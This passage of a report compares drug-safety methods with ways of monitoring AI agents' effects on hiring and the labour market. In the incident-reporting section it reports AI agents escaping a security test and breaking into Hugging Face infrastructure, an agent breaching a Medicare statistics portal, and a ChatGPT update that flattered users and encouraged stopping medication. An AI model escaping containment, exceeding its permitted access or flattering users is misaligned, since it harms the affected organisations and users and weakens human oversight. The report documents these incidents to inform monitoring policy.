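where *C* is the concentration of the drug, *I*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible effect and *IC*₅₀ is the concentration that produces half of it. For a profession, *C* could be the share of firms that use agents. If *I*ₘₐₓ is 1 and *IC*₅₀ is 40%, entry halves when 40% of firms use agents. When 80% do, it has fallen by two-thirds. Most of the effect comes from the early adopters, so a forecaster who extended the early trend in a straight line would predict too large a fall. Social effects can also follow the opposite pattern, with little change until most firms have agents, and nobody has measured the curve for any profession.

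Busso (2017), in *From an indirect response pharmacodynamic model towards a secondary signal model*, applied the model outside pharmacology, treating exercise as the dose and cycling performance as the response in six people who trained for 15 weeks. All four versions he tried fitted each person's results well, though one did somewhat better overall. This shows that the equations are flexible, but it is weak evidence that they can predict. A flexible model can easily fit labour market data even if it misrepresents what caused the changes.

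### Drug interactions and combinations of agents

One of the two main ways drugs interact is that one changes how much of the other is in the body. The antihistamine terfenadine, which is no longer on the market, blocks hERG, but the liver normally breaks down nearly all of it before it can reach the heart. The antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks the liver enzyme that does this, so taking the two together could be fatal.

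The drugs may also act on the same process without changing each other's levels. *Mechanism-Based Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Modeling* describes Hu and colleagues' model of two lung-cancer drugs that interact this way. Pemetrexed damages tumour cells, which compensate by strengthening a growth signal, and osimertinib then blocks that signal. Giving pemetrexed first worked better than giving both at once.

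Nobody can test every combination of drugs. The 656 drugs in the study by Lounkine and colleagues form 214,840 pairs and about 47 million groups of three, without counting differences in dose or in the order patients take them. Testing each pair in a separate trial of 100 people would require more than 21 million participants.

Pharmacologists avoid most of this work because many interactions pass through a small number of shared enzymes. If there were ten such enzymes, 6,560 measurements would show how each drug affects each enzyme, and a model could then predict which pairs are likely to interact. The FDA already relies on such calculations. *The Evolution and Future Directions of PBPK Modeling in FDA Regulatory Review* (Li, Sun and Zhang, 2025) found that 65 of the 245 new drugs approved from 2020 to 2024 had whole-body models as key evidence. These models were used to study drug interactions,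 among other things.

Different kinds of agents can interact in similar ways. Agents that write job applications may lead employers to drop cover letters, but employers that already use screening agents can still have every letter read and may keep requiring them. The order of adoption could therefore matter, as it does with the cancer drugs. Twenty kinds of agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and developers change their agents so often that a tested pair may no longer exist six months later.

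Pharmacologists can predict some drug interactions from the enzymes the drugs share, and a similar shortcut may work for AI agents. Agents that write applications, sales messages and complaints all take up the time of the staff who read what they send. An analyst could add up the staff hours each kind of agent uses instead of testing every pair of agents. This would miss interactions that don't involve staff time, such as applicants' agents learning which phrases a screening agent rates highly.

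### What carries over to AI agents

The equations are easier to transfer than the knowledge that pharmacologists put into them. An analyst can use the numbers of people entering and leaving a profession, which many professional bodies already record, to estimate how long it would take to shrink. Dose and compensation are harder to measure, but the analyst can at least ask how many firms use agents and what would bring newcomers back.

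Off-target prediction depends instead on a catalogue that chemists have built over decades by exposing proteins to compounds and recording what binds. *Progress in Natural Products Target Discovery Technology* describes one tool that draws on 580,496 binding records for 376,342 compounds and 3,068 protein targets. Chemists also have a workable measure of how similar two molecules are, so they can use old records to make predictions about a new drug.

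Researchers could start compiling a social version of this catalogue now, listing practices such as cover letters, peer review and junior training posts, and recording how strongly each had responded to each kind of agent, at what level of use and after how long. But a protein binds a given compound the same way in every laboratory, whereas two employers may respond differently to the same agent, and either may respond differently next year. There is also no accepted measure of how similar two agents' social effects are. For now, analysts can calculate how quickly a suspected effect would unfold but have no systematic way to search for effects that nobody suspects. Even drug regulators, who have a far better catalogue, find some unsuspected effects only by monitoring medicines after approval.

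## Drug-safety monitoring and its proposed use for AI

Regulators keep monitoring a medicine after they approve it because the trials before approval can show only some of its effects. One reason is that these trials are too small to reliably detect rare effects. They generally have no more than 3,000 participants (Balendran, Benchoufi et al., *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, 2024). Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000. Even if all 3,000 participants took it, the chance of seeing at least one case would be 26%, and one case would be weak evidence that the drug was responsible. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company would have to give the drug to about 30,000 people.

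Trials are also short and selective. They tend to exclude very old and very young patients and people with several illnesses or prescriptions, and a one-year trial can't reveal a harm that takes three years to develop. Pharmacovigilance is the practice of finding such harms among ordinary patients.

### From a suspicion to a confirmed harm

Drug-safety monitoring usually starts when a patient, doctor or manufacturer suspects that a drug caused harm and files a case report. The report describes the patient, the dose, the dates, any other medicines and what happened. Regulators find most safety problems in databases of these reports, such as the FDA's FAERS and the World Health Organization's VigiBase, according to *SurVigilance* (2025).

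People fall ill for many reasons, so a single report of illness after taking a drug is weak evidence that the drug caused it. Analysts therefore use a disproportionality test, which checks whether a harm is reported unusually often with one drug. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Reports naming the harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The drug** | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| **All other drugs** | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

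The ratio of the two shares is 10. If the drug were like the others, about 2 of its reports would name the harm instead of 20. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 6 to 16.

But the ratio doesn't measure risk, because nobody has counted the patients who took the drug. Twenty cases would mean a risk of one in 1,000 if 20,000 patients took it and one in 100,000 if two million did, but the ratio would be 10 either way. Analysts call such a ratio a safety signal, a pattern that deserves investigation.

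The next step is to check health records, which show who took the drug and who fell ill, whether or not anyone suspected a connection. Suppose they show 30 cases among 100,000 users and 10 among 100,000 similar patients on other treatments. The drug then appears to triple the risk, adding two cases per 10,000 users. This conclusion depends on the two groups being similar. If doctors gave the new drug mainly to their sickest patients, those patients' poorer health could explain the difference.

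Doctors can test whether a drug is harming an individual patient by stopping it to see whether the problem goes away (dechallenge), then restarting it to see whether the problem returns (rechallenge). A rash that fades when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it is strong evidence that the drug is the cause. The method works only for harms that appear quickly and can be reversed. Stopping a drug doesn't undo a stroke, for example, and few doctors would restart a drug that might have caused one.

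### What distorts the reports

Most harms never reach the databases. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median underreporting rate of 94%. This can distort the ratio in the example because doctors report some drugs and some harms much more readily than others. If they failed to report 94% of everything, both shares would stay the same and the ratio would still be 10.

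Publicity can raise the ratio even when the drug hasn't changed. If a newspaper blames the drug for the harm and 30 more affected patients then come forward, 50 of the drug's 230 reports name the harm, and the ratio jumps from 10 to about 22. Reports about other drugs can also hide a harm by lowering the ratio. If another drug in the database adds 900 reports of the same harm, the comparison share rises from 1% to 9%, and the first drug's ratio falls from 10 to 1.1.

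Anyone can download some of these databases. Tuccori, Bate and colleagues (2024), in *Traditional and innovative approaches for signal detection*, complain that many researchers now analyse them without the necessary skills. Spurious findings from such analyses may discourage people from taking safe drugs.

A good way to guard against false findings is to calibrate the method on pairs of drugs and illnesses already known to be unrelated. If 15 of 50 such pairs produce a ratio above 2, a ratio of 2 is very weak evidence of a real link. In a similar test in 2014, Martijn Schuemie and colleagues applied each of three published designs for studying health records to drugs that nobody believed caused the illness in question. The designs produced "significant" results far too often. The team estimated that at least 54% of the significant findings in the literature would no longer be significant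 after calibration.

Researchers could check claims about AI agents the same way, using jobs that agents can't do, such as roofing. The check is less reliable than in medicine, though, because office workers who can't find jobs may retrain as roofers.

### A vaccine withdrawn after fourteen months

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. During the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. One of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants had also developed it, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

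By early July 1999, VAERS, the national reporting system for vaccines, had received 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Trudy Murphy and colleagues later compared 429 affected infants with healthy ones. They found that the risk was roughly 20 times higher three to 14 days after the first dose, and they estimated about one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated.

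Reports worked quickly here because the illness was rare and sudden and began within days of a dose with a known date. Rofecoxib, the painkiller that caused heart attacks, was a much harder case because heart attacks are common among older people, so doctors had little reason to suspect a painkiller. The drug went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it only in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial. A gradual drop in junior hiring resembles the heart attacks because it has many ordinary causes and no single case looks strange.

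### Proposals to monitor AI in the same way

Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for the monitoring of algorithms in healthcare. To put it into practice, Balendran and colleagues want patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers to file case reports that give the system's version and the circumstances of the error. The reports would use a shared vocabulary so that analysts could combine them across hospitals. Each system would also come with a list of its known adverse effects and how often they occur, like the leaflet in a box of pills.

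They suggest replacing dechallenge with reproducing the error and then removing parts of the system one at a time to find the cause. This is easier than experimenting on a patient because engineers can give a saved copy of the system the same input a thousand times. However, the method explains only what the system did, not how employers or anyone else responded.

Current practice falls well short of this even in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

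In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose that members of the public report bad experiences with a particular AI system to an administrator, who looks for patterns and acts on them. They know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI. Their main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the model now flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. This problem came to light without a reporting scheme, but it affected nearly everyone at once and people found the screenshots entertaining. A less entertaining fault that affected only a small group might never have attracted attention.

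Developers may also have reasons not to look for problems. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore recommends that a regulator, rather than the companies, run the reporting system, as with medicines.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, make the proposal that comes closest to covering higher-order effects. They want governments to link three kinds of data: which industries and regions use AI, what people use it for, and what happens to those people and to society. Linking these data would let researchers see effects that no individual would think to report. For example, a government could compare the volume of AI use in each region with employment there. Usage data might also show that many companies screen CVs with the same few systems, so that one system's bias could shut an applicant out of a large part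 of the job market.

### Incident databases and reporting duties in late 2026

Most public records of AI harms come from the news. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD both collect press stories. The OECD monitor logged 10,196 incidents and hazards between 2014 and 2024.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising count of reported AI incidents can mean that AI is doing more harm per use, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. If harms double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third. They recommend estimating harm and use separately, and declining to answer when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

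They tried this on conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the increase probably comes from three entries that described general patterns instead of single cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase is almost no evidence of whether chatbots became more dangerous.

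Mengesha and colleagues also warn that news-based databases under-represent chronic and diffuse harms. Newspapers can cover a lawsuit over a teenager's death, for example, but are unlikely to cover a junior job that a firm never advertised.

Legal duties to report focus even more on sudden disasters. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the main duties for developers of the most advanced models.

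| Law | Status in late 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Starts in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Starts in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| **European Union, AI Act** | In force | "Without undue delay" |

The three states use essentially the same narrow definition of a reportable incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's definition includes loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and the public has no right to see the reports. The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, but it has postponed its main rules for such systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

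An incident in July 2026 showed how much these duties leave out. OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said this fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure inadequate and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether the company had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable, while Fischer and Presta think it arguably falls outside the Act's definition.

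Companies that do report can be slow. After one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company took a month to tell the government, and it sent the report to a general public inbox. GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during testing, with independent investigations of the serious ones. These changes would help with break-ins, but they wouldn't require anyone to report indirect effects, such as employers having stopped relying on cover letters.

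### Switching ChatGPT off in Italy

Occasionally a whole country temporarily stops using a technology. This is the closest societal equivalent to a dechallenge, in which a patient stops taking a drug to see whether a suspected side effect subsides. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April.

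David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using records from the code-sharing site GitHub. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 users, Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days without ChatGPT and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians turned to tools to bypass internet blocks. In a later version, with more than 36,000 users, they found instead that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The size of the effect is still very uncertain because the results changed so much with the sample and the measure.

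Investors responded too. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed ones. This is a second-order effect, but share returns reflect investors' expectations for the firms, which may differ from what actually happened to them.

More recently, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao studied service outages and found that trading in US shares declined while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just been in the news. Outages are in some ways a better test than the ban because they come without warning, so people can't prepare. They also happen repeatedly, with each outage a new dechallenge and each recovery a rechallenge, so a single coincidence can't explain an effect that recurs across many outages.

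Their weakness is that they last only hours, and a short withdrawal can reveal only effects that reverse quickly. In the indirect response model, if an effect takes a typical time τ to fade, the share of it that has disappeared after a withdrawal of length *T* is

1 − e^(−*T*/τ)

Italy's ban lasted 28 days. In that time, a backlog of applications that clears in about three days would have disappeared almost completely. If employers take about a year to change their hiring habits, only 7% of the effect would have disappeared. In the invented profession where 5% of experts leave each year, τ is 20 years, so 0.4% of the effect would have disappeared.

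ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so the slower effects had hardly started. Some effects, such as a switch from open applications to referrals, may not reverse at all. If they persisted during a ban, that wouldn't rule out AI as the cause, just as lasting damage from a stroke doesn't rule out a drug the patient has stopped taking.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on how long AI services are down each month, mainly because outages do more damage as people come to rely on AI. These figures would also give researchers a list of dechallenges. Developers could make the list much more useful by scheduling maintenance at random times in different regions.

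### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

At a workshop in Hanover in February 2025, 29 researchers who study trustworthy AI or the quality of research repeatedly compared medical AI with medicines. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026) say the comparison helps make the case for proper trials and continued monitoring, but warn against taking it too far. Unlike a drug, whose chemical composition is fixed, an AI system can change through updates and retraining, and its effects depend on the setting. They add that researchers can still measure these effects, just as pharmacologists can show that a drug works without knowing how.

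Constant change does weaken the disproportionality test. If the 200 reports in the earlier example were spread evenly across twelve monthly versions of an agent, each version would have about 17 reports, with fewer than two naming the harm. Analysts could pool similar versions, at the risk of missing a fault in one of them. Updates can also help analysts trace a problem, because if it starts on the day of an update, the update is a likely cause.

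For higher-order effects, a more serious difficulty is that nobody knows who the victims are. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 100 junior posts, and agents lead firms to cut the posts to 80. Twenty of the 9,920 rejected applicants would otherwise have been hired, but none of them can report the harm because they don't know they are among the 20. A fall in public trust is even harder to report, since it may consist of small changes in millions of people.

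Monitoring of AI agents would also lack a group of unexposed people. A disproportionality test compares one product with the rest, so it can't detect a harm they all share. If every brand of agent pushed employers towards hiring by referral, 10% of the reports on each brand might mention it, and every brand's ratio would be 1. Comparing users with non-users, as drug researchers do with health records, doesn't solve this, because a job-seeker who never uses an agent still competes with people who do. Researchers can still compare early adopters with late ones, but this gives weaker evidence than comparing patients who took a pill with patients who didn't.

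### What usage logs can and can't add

Those who favour monitoring can reply that AI developers have more detailed data on use than drug regulators do. A prescription record shows that a patient collected pills but may not show whether the patient took them. An agent's log can record the time, task and model version for every use. Anthropic already has a system, Clio, that groups conversations with its Claude models by topic to find uses that nobody anticipated. With access to logs, analysts could count uses instead of guessing at them, and could distinguish a more harmful product from a more popular one.

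Logs and reports can also fill each other's gaps. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that descriptions of using it for therapy or companionship increased substantially after a new model came out in May 2024. The trend was visible in the posts almost as it happened, but measuring how common such use was would have required usage data.

The reply is convincing about exposure but much less so about outcomes. The log of an agent that applies for jobs ends when it submits the application, and what the employer does next appears in the employer's records, if anywhere. Researchers would therefore have to combine logs with payroll or vacancy data, much as drug-safety researchers combine prescriptions with hospital records. The logs themselves may also be hard to obtain, because users expect their conversations to stay private, companies treat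 usage figures for each industry as a commercial secret, and people who run freely downloadable models on their own machines leave no central log.

Organisations could supply some of the missing reports. A rejected applicant can't tell whether agents are the reason they didn't get a job, but a personnel manager knows when and why the firm stopped asking for cover letters. If a few hundred employers, journals and courts reported changes in their procedures every three months, analysts would know when each change happened and could compare the organisations that had changed with those that hadn't.

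## Observed effects on work

Employers don't yet report changes in their hiring procedures, but payroll records, surveys and job platforms show some of what they have done. Most of this evidence concerns generative AI in general, especially chatbots. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) includes figures up to the first half of 2026, but places only two quarters of its data in the era of AI agents.

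### Tasks handed to agents

The evidence for first-order effects is strongest in software, where every change to a program leaves a dated record. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The second figure is a poor measure of value because an agent can write a lot of code for a feature that needs little.

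OpenAI reported in November on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. OpenAI builds the agents it uses, so most employers are probably well behind it.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides more representative but older evidence, from a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, from accountants to teachers. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 28% of workers used one every day and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. But 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. Software can therefore take over many tasks without the employer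 needing fewer people, at least for a while.

### Fewer young people hired

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, until June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

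Firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but did not dismiss more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* reports similar results. The number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of change in exposure, while the change in total employment was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the 8% reflects the comparison group, because employment of young people held up in healthcare and other in-person services.

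#### Rival explanations

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and employers that depend on borrowing may have cut back for that reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar exposure to interest rates. The gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI barely changed, from 17.9% to 17.8%.

Education matters much more. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrank to 9%, with a margin of error that includes zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are especially good at the knowledge that formal education teaches, so education may also be the route by which AI affects hiring. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

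A third possibility is that employers hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then cut back. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) bases this argument on the timing stated in its title. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different paths, especially during the pandemic, but reply that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell below it. The gap between the two groups also persists when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

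Weak demand for labour is harder to rule out as an explanation. Hiring has slowed for all ages since 2022, and exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. A general hiring slowdown would therefore reduce the number of young workers in exposed jobs fastest, even if AI had no effect. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

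#### The Danish comparison

Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether the firms that adopted chatbots were the ones that stopped hiring, which the American payroll data can't show. They linked their survey to official records of pay, hours and jobs up to December 2024. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and kept young workers at the same rate as those that didn't. The average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out any larger than 2%.

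This is the best reason to doubt that chatbots caused most of the early decline. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the records end before agents came into wide use. The comparison group was also exposed to chatbots, since about 40% of workers had used them at work even where employers did nothing to promote them. If adopters took business from their rivals, or if firms without chatbots held off hiring because they expected to need fewer people, chatbots would have affected both groups and the comparison would miss this.

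In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found early signs that adoption of generative AI hurts junior workers more than senior ones. Such studies often infer adoption from job advertisements that mention generative AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard question how well these advertisements reflect actual use.

#### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its path from 2005 to 2019, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people never being hired, and lists AI, higher interest rates and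 the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes.

The gap is measured against a projected trend line. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 for any other reason, such as an ageing workforce, the whole gap would disappear. The size of the gap also depends on which jobs are counted. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, starts from five office-based industries and gets a headline figure twice as large.

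The report's figures on job advertisements are more informative, because they compare industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. Even this measure is flawed, because employers who use AI to write advertisements may post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

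RAISE US has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's main partners, though a report that people may be losing jobs to AI is unflattering to them.

### What happened to the written application

The cover-letter example has a real counterpart on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the site's internal records for 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the freelancer's profile.

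Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade how well proposals were tailored to the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. The model answered nine questions about each proposal, such as whether the writer understood the goal of the task. The five questions about the particular job counted double, and a near-copy of another proposal by the same person scored zero on those five.

Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Applications took only a minute and a half on average, but that was enough to separate people who had read the job description from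 people who hadn't. Economists call such a proposal a signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 theory that a difficult act can reveal quality if able people find it easier.

Proposals written with the button scored 11.9 on average, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Those that took more time tended to score lower. Tailoring no longer predicted who would do the job well, and by 2024 the same one-standard-deviation improvement was worth only $15. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers seriously considered about 17 of them, up from 12, so a larger share went unread.

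#### Who lost

To find out who lost, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often, the least able fifth were hired 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired less able people but paid them less. The most able freelancers lost work because they tend to charge more, and without a way to show their ability they had to compete on price.

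These losses were simulated, not observed. The simulation removes all the information in proposals, whereas the value employers actually placed on tailoring fell by about 40%. It also assumes that AI changed nothing else. On the real site, the average winning bid fell by about 5%, but so did bids in general. The share of jobs completed fell by only 1%, which is hard to reconcile with a large drop in the ability of the programmers hired, unless AI also made weaker programmers better at the work. It is well established that employers stopped trusting proposals, but not who was worse off as a result.

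Other experiments support parts of this account. Columbia Business School describes one in which AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4% to 9%. In a Dutch study, recruiters gave higher marks to letters written with ChatGPT but didn't invite the writers to more interviews, according to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances*. The less qualified applicants gained the most, which made it harder to pick out the best ones.

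Employers now need another way to judge applicants. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests live interviews, live tests and short trial contracts. All three take more of the employer's time than reading a cover letter. A wide shift to personal referrals would shut out newcomers without contacts, but such a shift is still conjecture.

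### When one applicant's gain is another's loss

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Freelancers with access to the writing tool got more interviews, as Knowledge at Wharton reports, but a good letter became a much weaker predictor of who would be interviewed or hired. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) said that employers stopped relying on the letters.

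Both findings can be true because of spillovers, which are effects of a treatment on people who did not receive it. Applications per job more than doubled in Galdin and Silbert's data, but the share of jobs that ended in a hire fell by 3%. There were no extra jobs to win, so a freelancer who won one with a better letter usually took it from someone else.

Suppose 200 people in a town apply for 100 jobs, and a charity gives some of them an AI writing tool that makes them more attractive to employers. The numbers in the table are invented.

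| Applicants with the tool | Hired, with tool | Hired, without tool | Hired, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 50% | 50% |
| **25%** | 65% | 45% | 50% |
| **50%** | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| **75%** | 55% | 35% | 50% |
| **All** | 50% | – | 50% |

The tool has no net benefit for any of the three middle towns. A simple trial in one of them would still show a 20-percentage-point increase in a person's chance of a job, because the control group is worse off than it would be if nobody had the tool.

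In 2013 Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues published a trial designed to detect whether helping some jobseekers left others worse off. It tested intensive job counselling for French graduates under 30 who had been out of work for some time. The researchers divided 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels, offering counselling to none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the eligible jobseekers. They then randomly chose which individuals got the offer. This let them compare people with and without the offer in the same area, as in an ordinary trial, and also check whether people without it did worse in areas where more of their rivals had help.

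After eight months, jobseekers offered counselling were more likely to have a stable job than others in the same area. But the gain soon faded, and part of it came at the expense of those others, especially where jobs were scarce, so the programme had little net benefit.

No trial of AI in hiring appears to have used this two-stage design. The largest trial of writing help, by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton, covered nearly half a million jobseekers on an online platform and found that those who got algorithmic help with their CVs were hired 8% more often. That figure measures the benefit to a person who gets help while others go without. A job platform could run the French design cheaply by varying the share of applicants offered an agent across cities or occupations.

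### Experienced workers, labour's share and productivity

Evidence on third-order effects is the thinnest. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that junior posts trained the experienced workers of the future, and that AI has removed the reason to pay for those posts. The argument is plausible, but no shortage of experienced workers has appeared yet. In the ADP data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations rose by about 10%.

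A shortage of experts should not have appeared yet. In the hypothetical profession where 5% of experts leave each year, if one-fifth fewer people entered, the number of experts would fall by only about 3% in three and a half years.

People may also be able to enter a profession without starting in a junior post. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, and that the earnings of users who did so grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. If AI makes it easier to switch careers, some professions could make up for missing juniors with recruits from other occupations. But most of the moves were into IT support and office work, where formal qualifications matter little, so the same may not happen in law or accountancy.

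Two national figures are often cited as signs of a wider change. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Replacing workers with software would be expected to lower this share, but so would very large profits at the companies that sell chips and computing power, even if no agent had replaced anyone. Labour's share had also been falling gradually for years before ChatGPT.

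The other figure, output per hour, shows no boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it was 2.1% higher in nonfarm businesses than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range for the past two years. That doesn't rule out gains within particular firms. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the present with the early years of other general-purpose technologies, when firms spent heavily on reorganising before they saw much benefit. But output per hour is growing no faster than it was, and anyone who claims that agents have already transformed the economy has to explain why.

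### How well the biologists' models fit

A good fit in hindsight proves little, but it is still useful to ask which results people could have predicted from links they knew about before 2022.

A signed network would have been enough to predict the fall in the value of tailored proposals. AI makes proposals easier to tailor, so tailoring reveals less about the applicant and employers give it less weight. The prediction is definite because no known route has the opposite effect. The prediction for able freelancers is conditional, since they lose their signal but also save time on writing. Galdin and Silbert note that the losses would have been much smaller if able freelancers had tended to charge less. The result depends on the strength and sign of one link, as it did for honest applicants at the invented grant fund, and Galdin and Silbert needed detailed data to estimate it.

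An analyst who knew only whether each effect was positive or negative could not have predicted the fall in young people's employment either. AI can do some of a junior's tasks, which reduces hiring, but it also makes the firm's work cheaper, which can bring in more customers and raise hiring. To predict that employment would fall among young workers but not experienced ones, the analyst would have had to represent the two groups separately in the network and know which tasks each group does.

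The indirect response model does better on the order of events. It implies that hiring changes well before total employment does, and the payroll data show this pattern. High interest rates or weak demand would produce the same sequence, so we can't infer from the match whether AI is the cause.

An analyst could not have used either model to predict how fast employers would react. On Freelancer.com, employers began to give less weight to tailored proposals within months of ChatGPT's release. Jobs there last hours or days, so employers quickly learn whether a good proposal leads to good work. A firm that recruits a few graduates each autumn might need several years to learn the same thing.

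## Observed effects on public information

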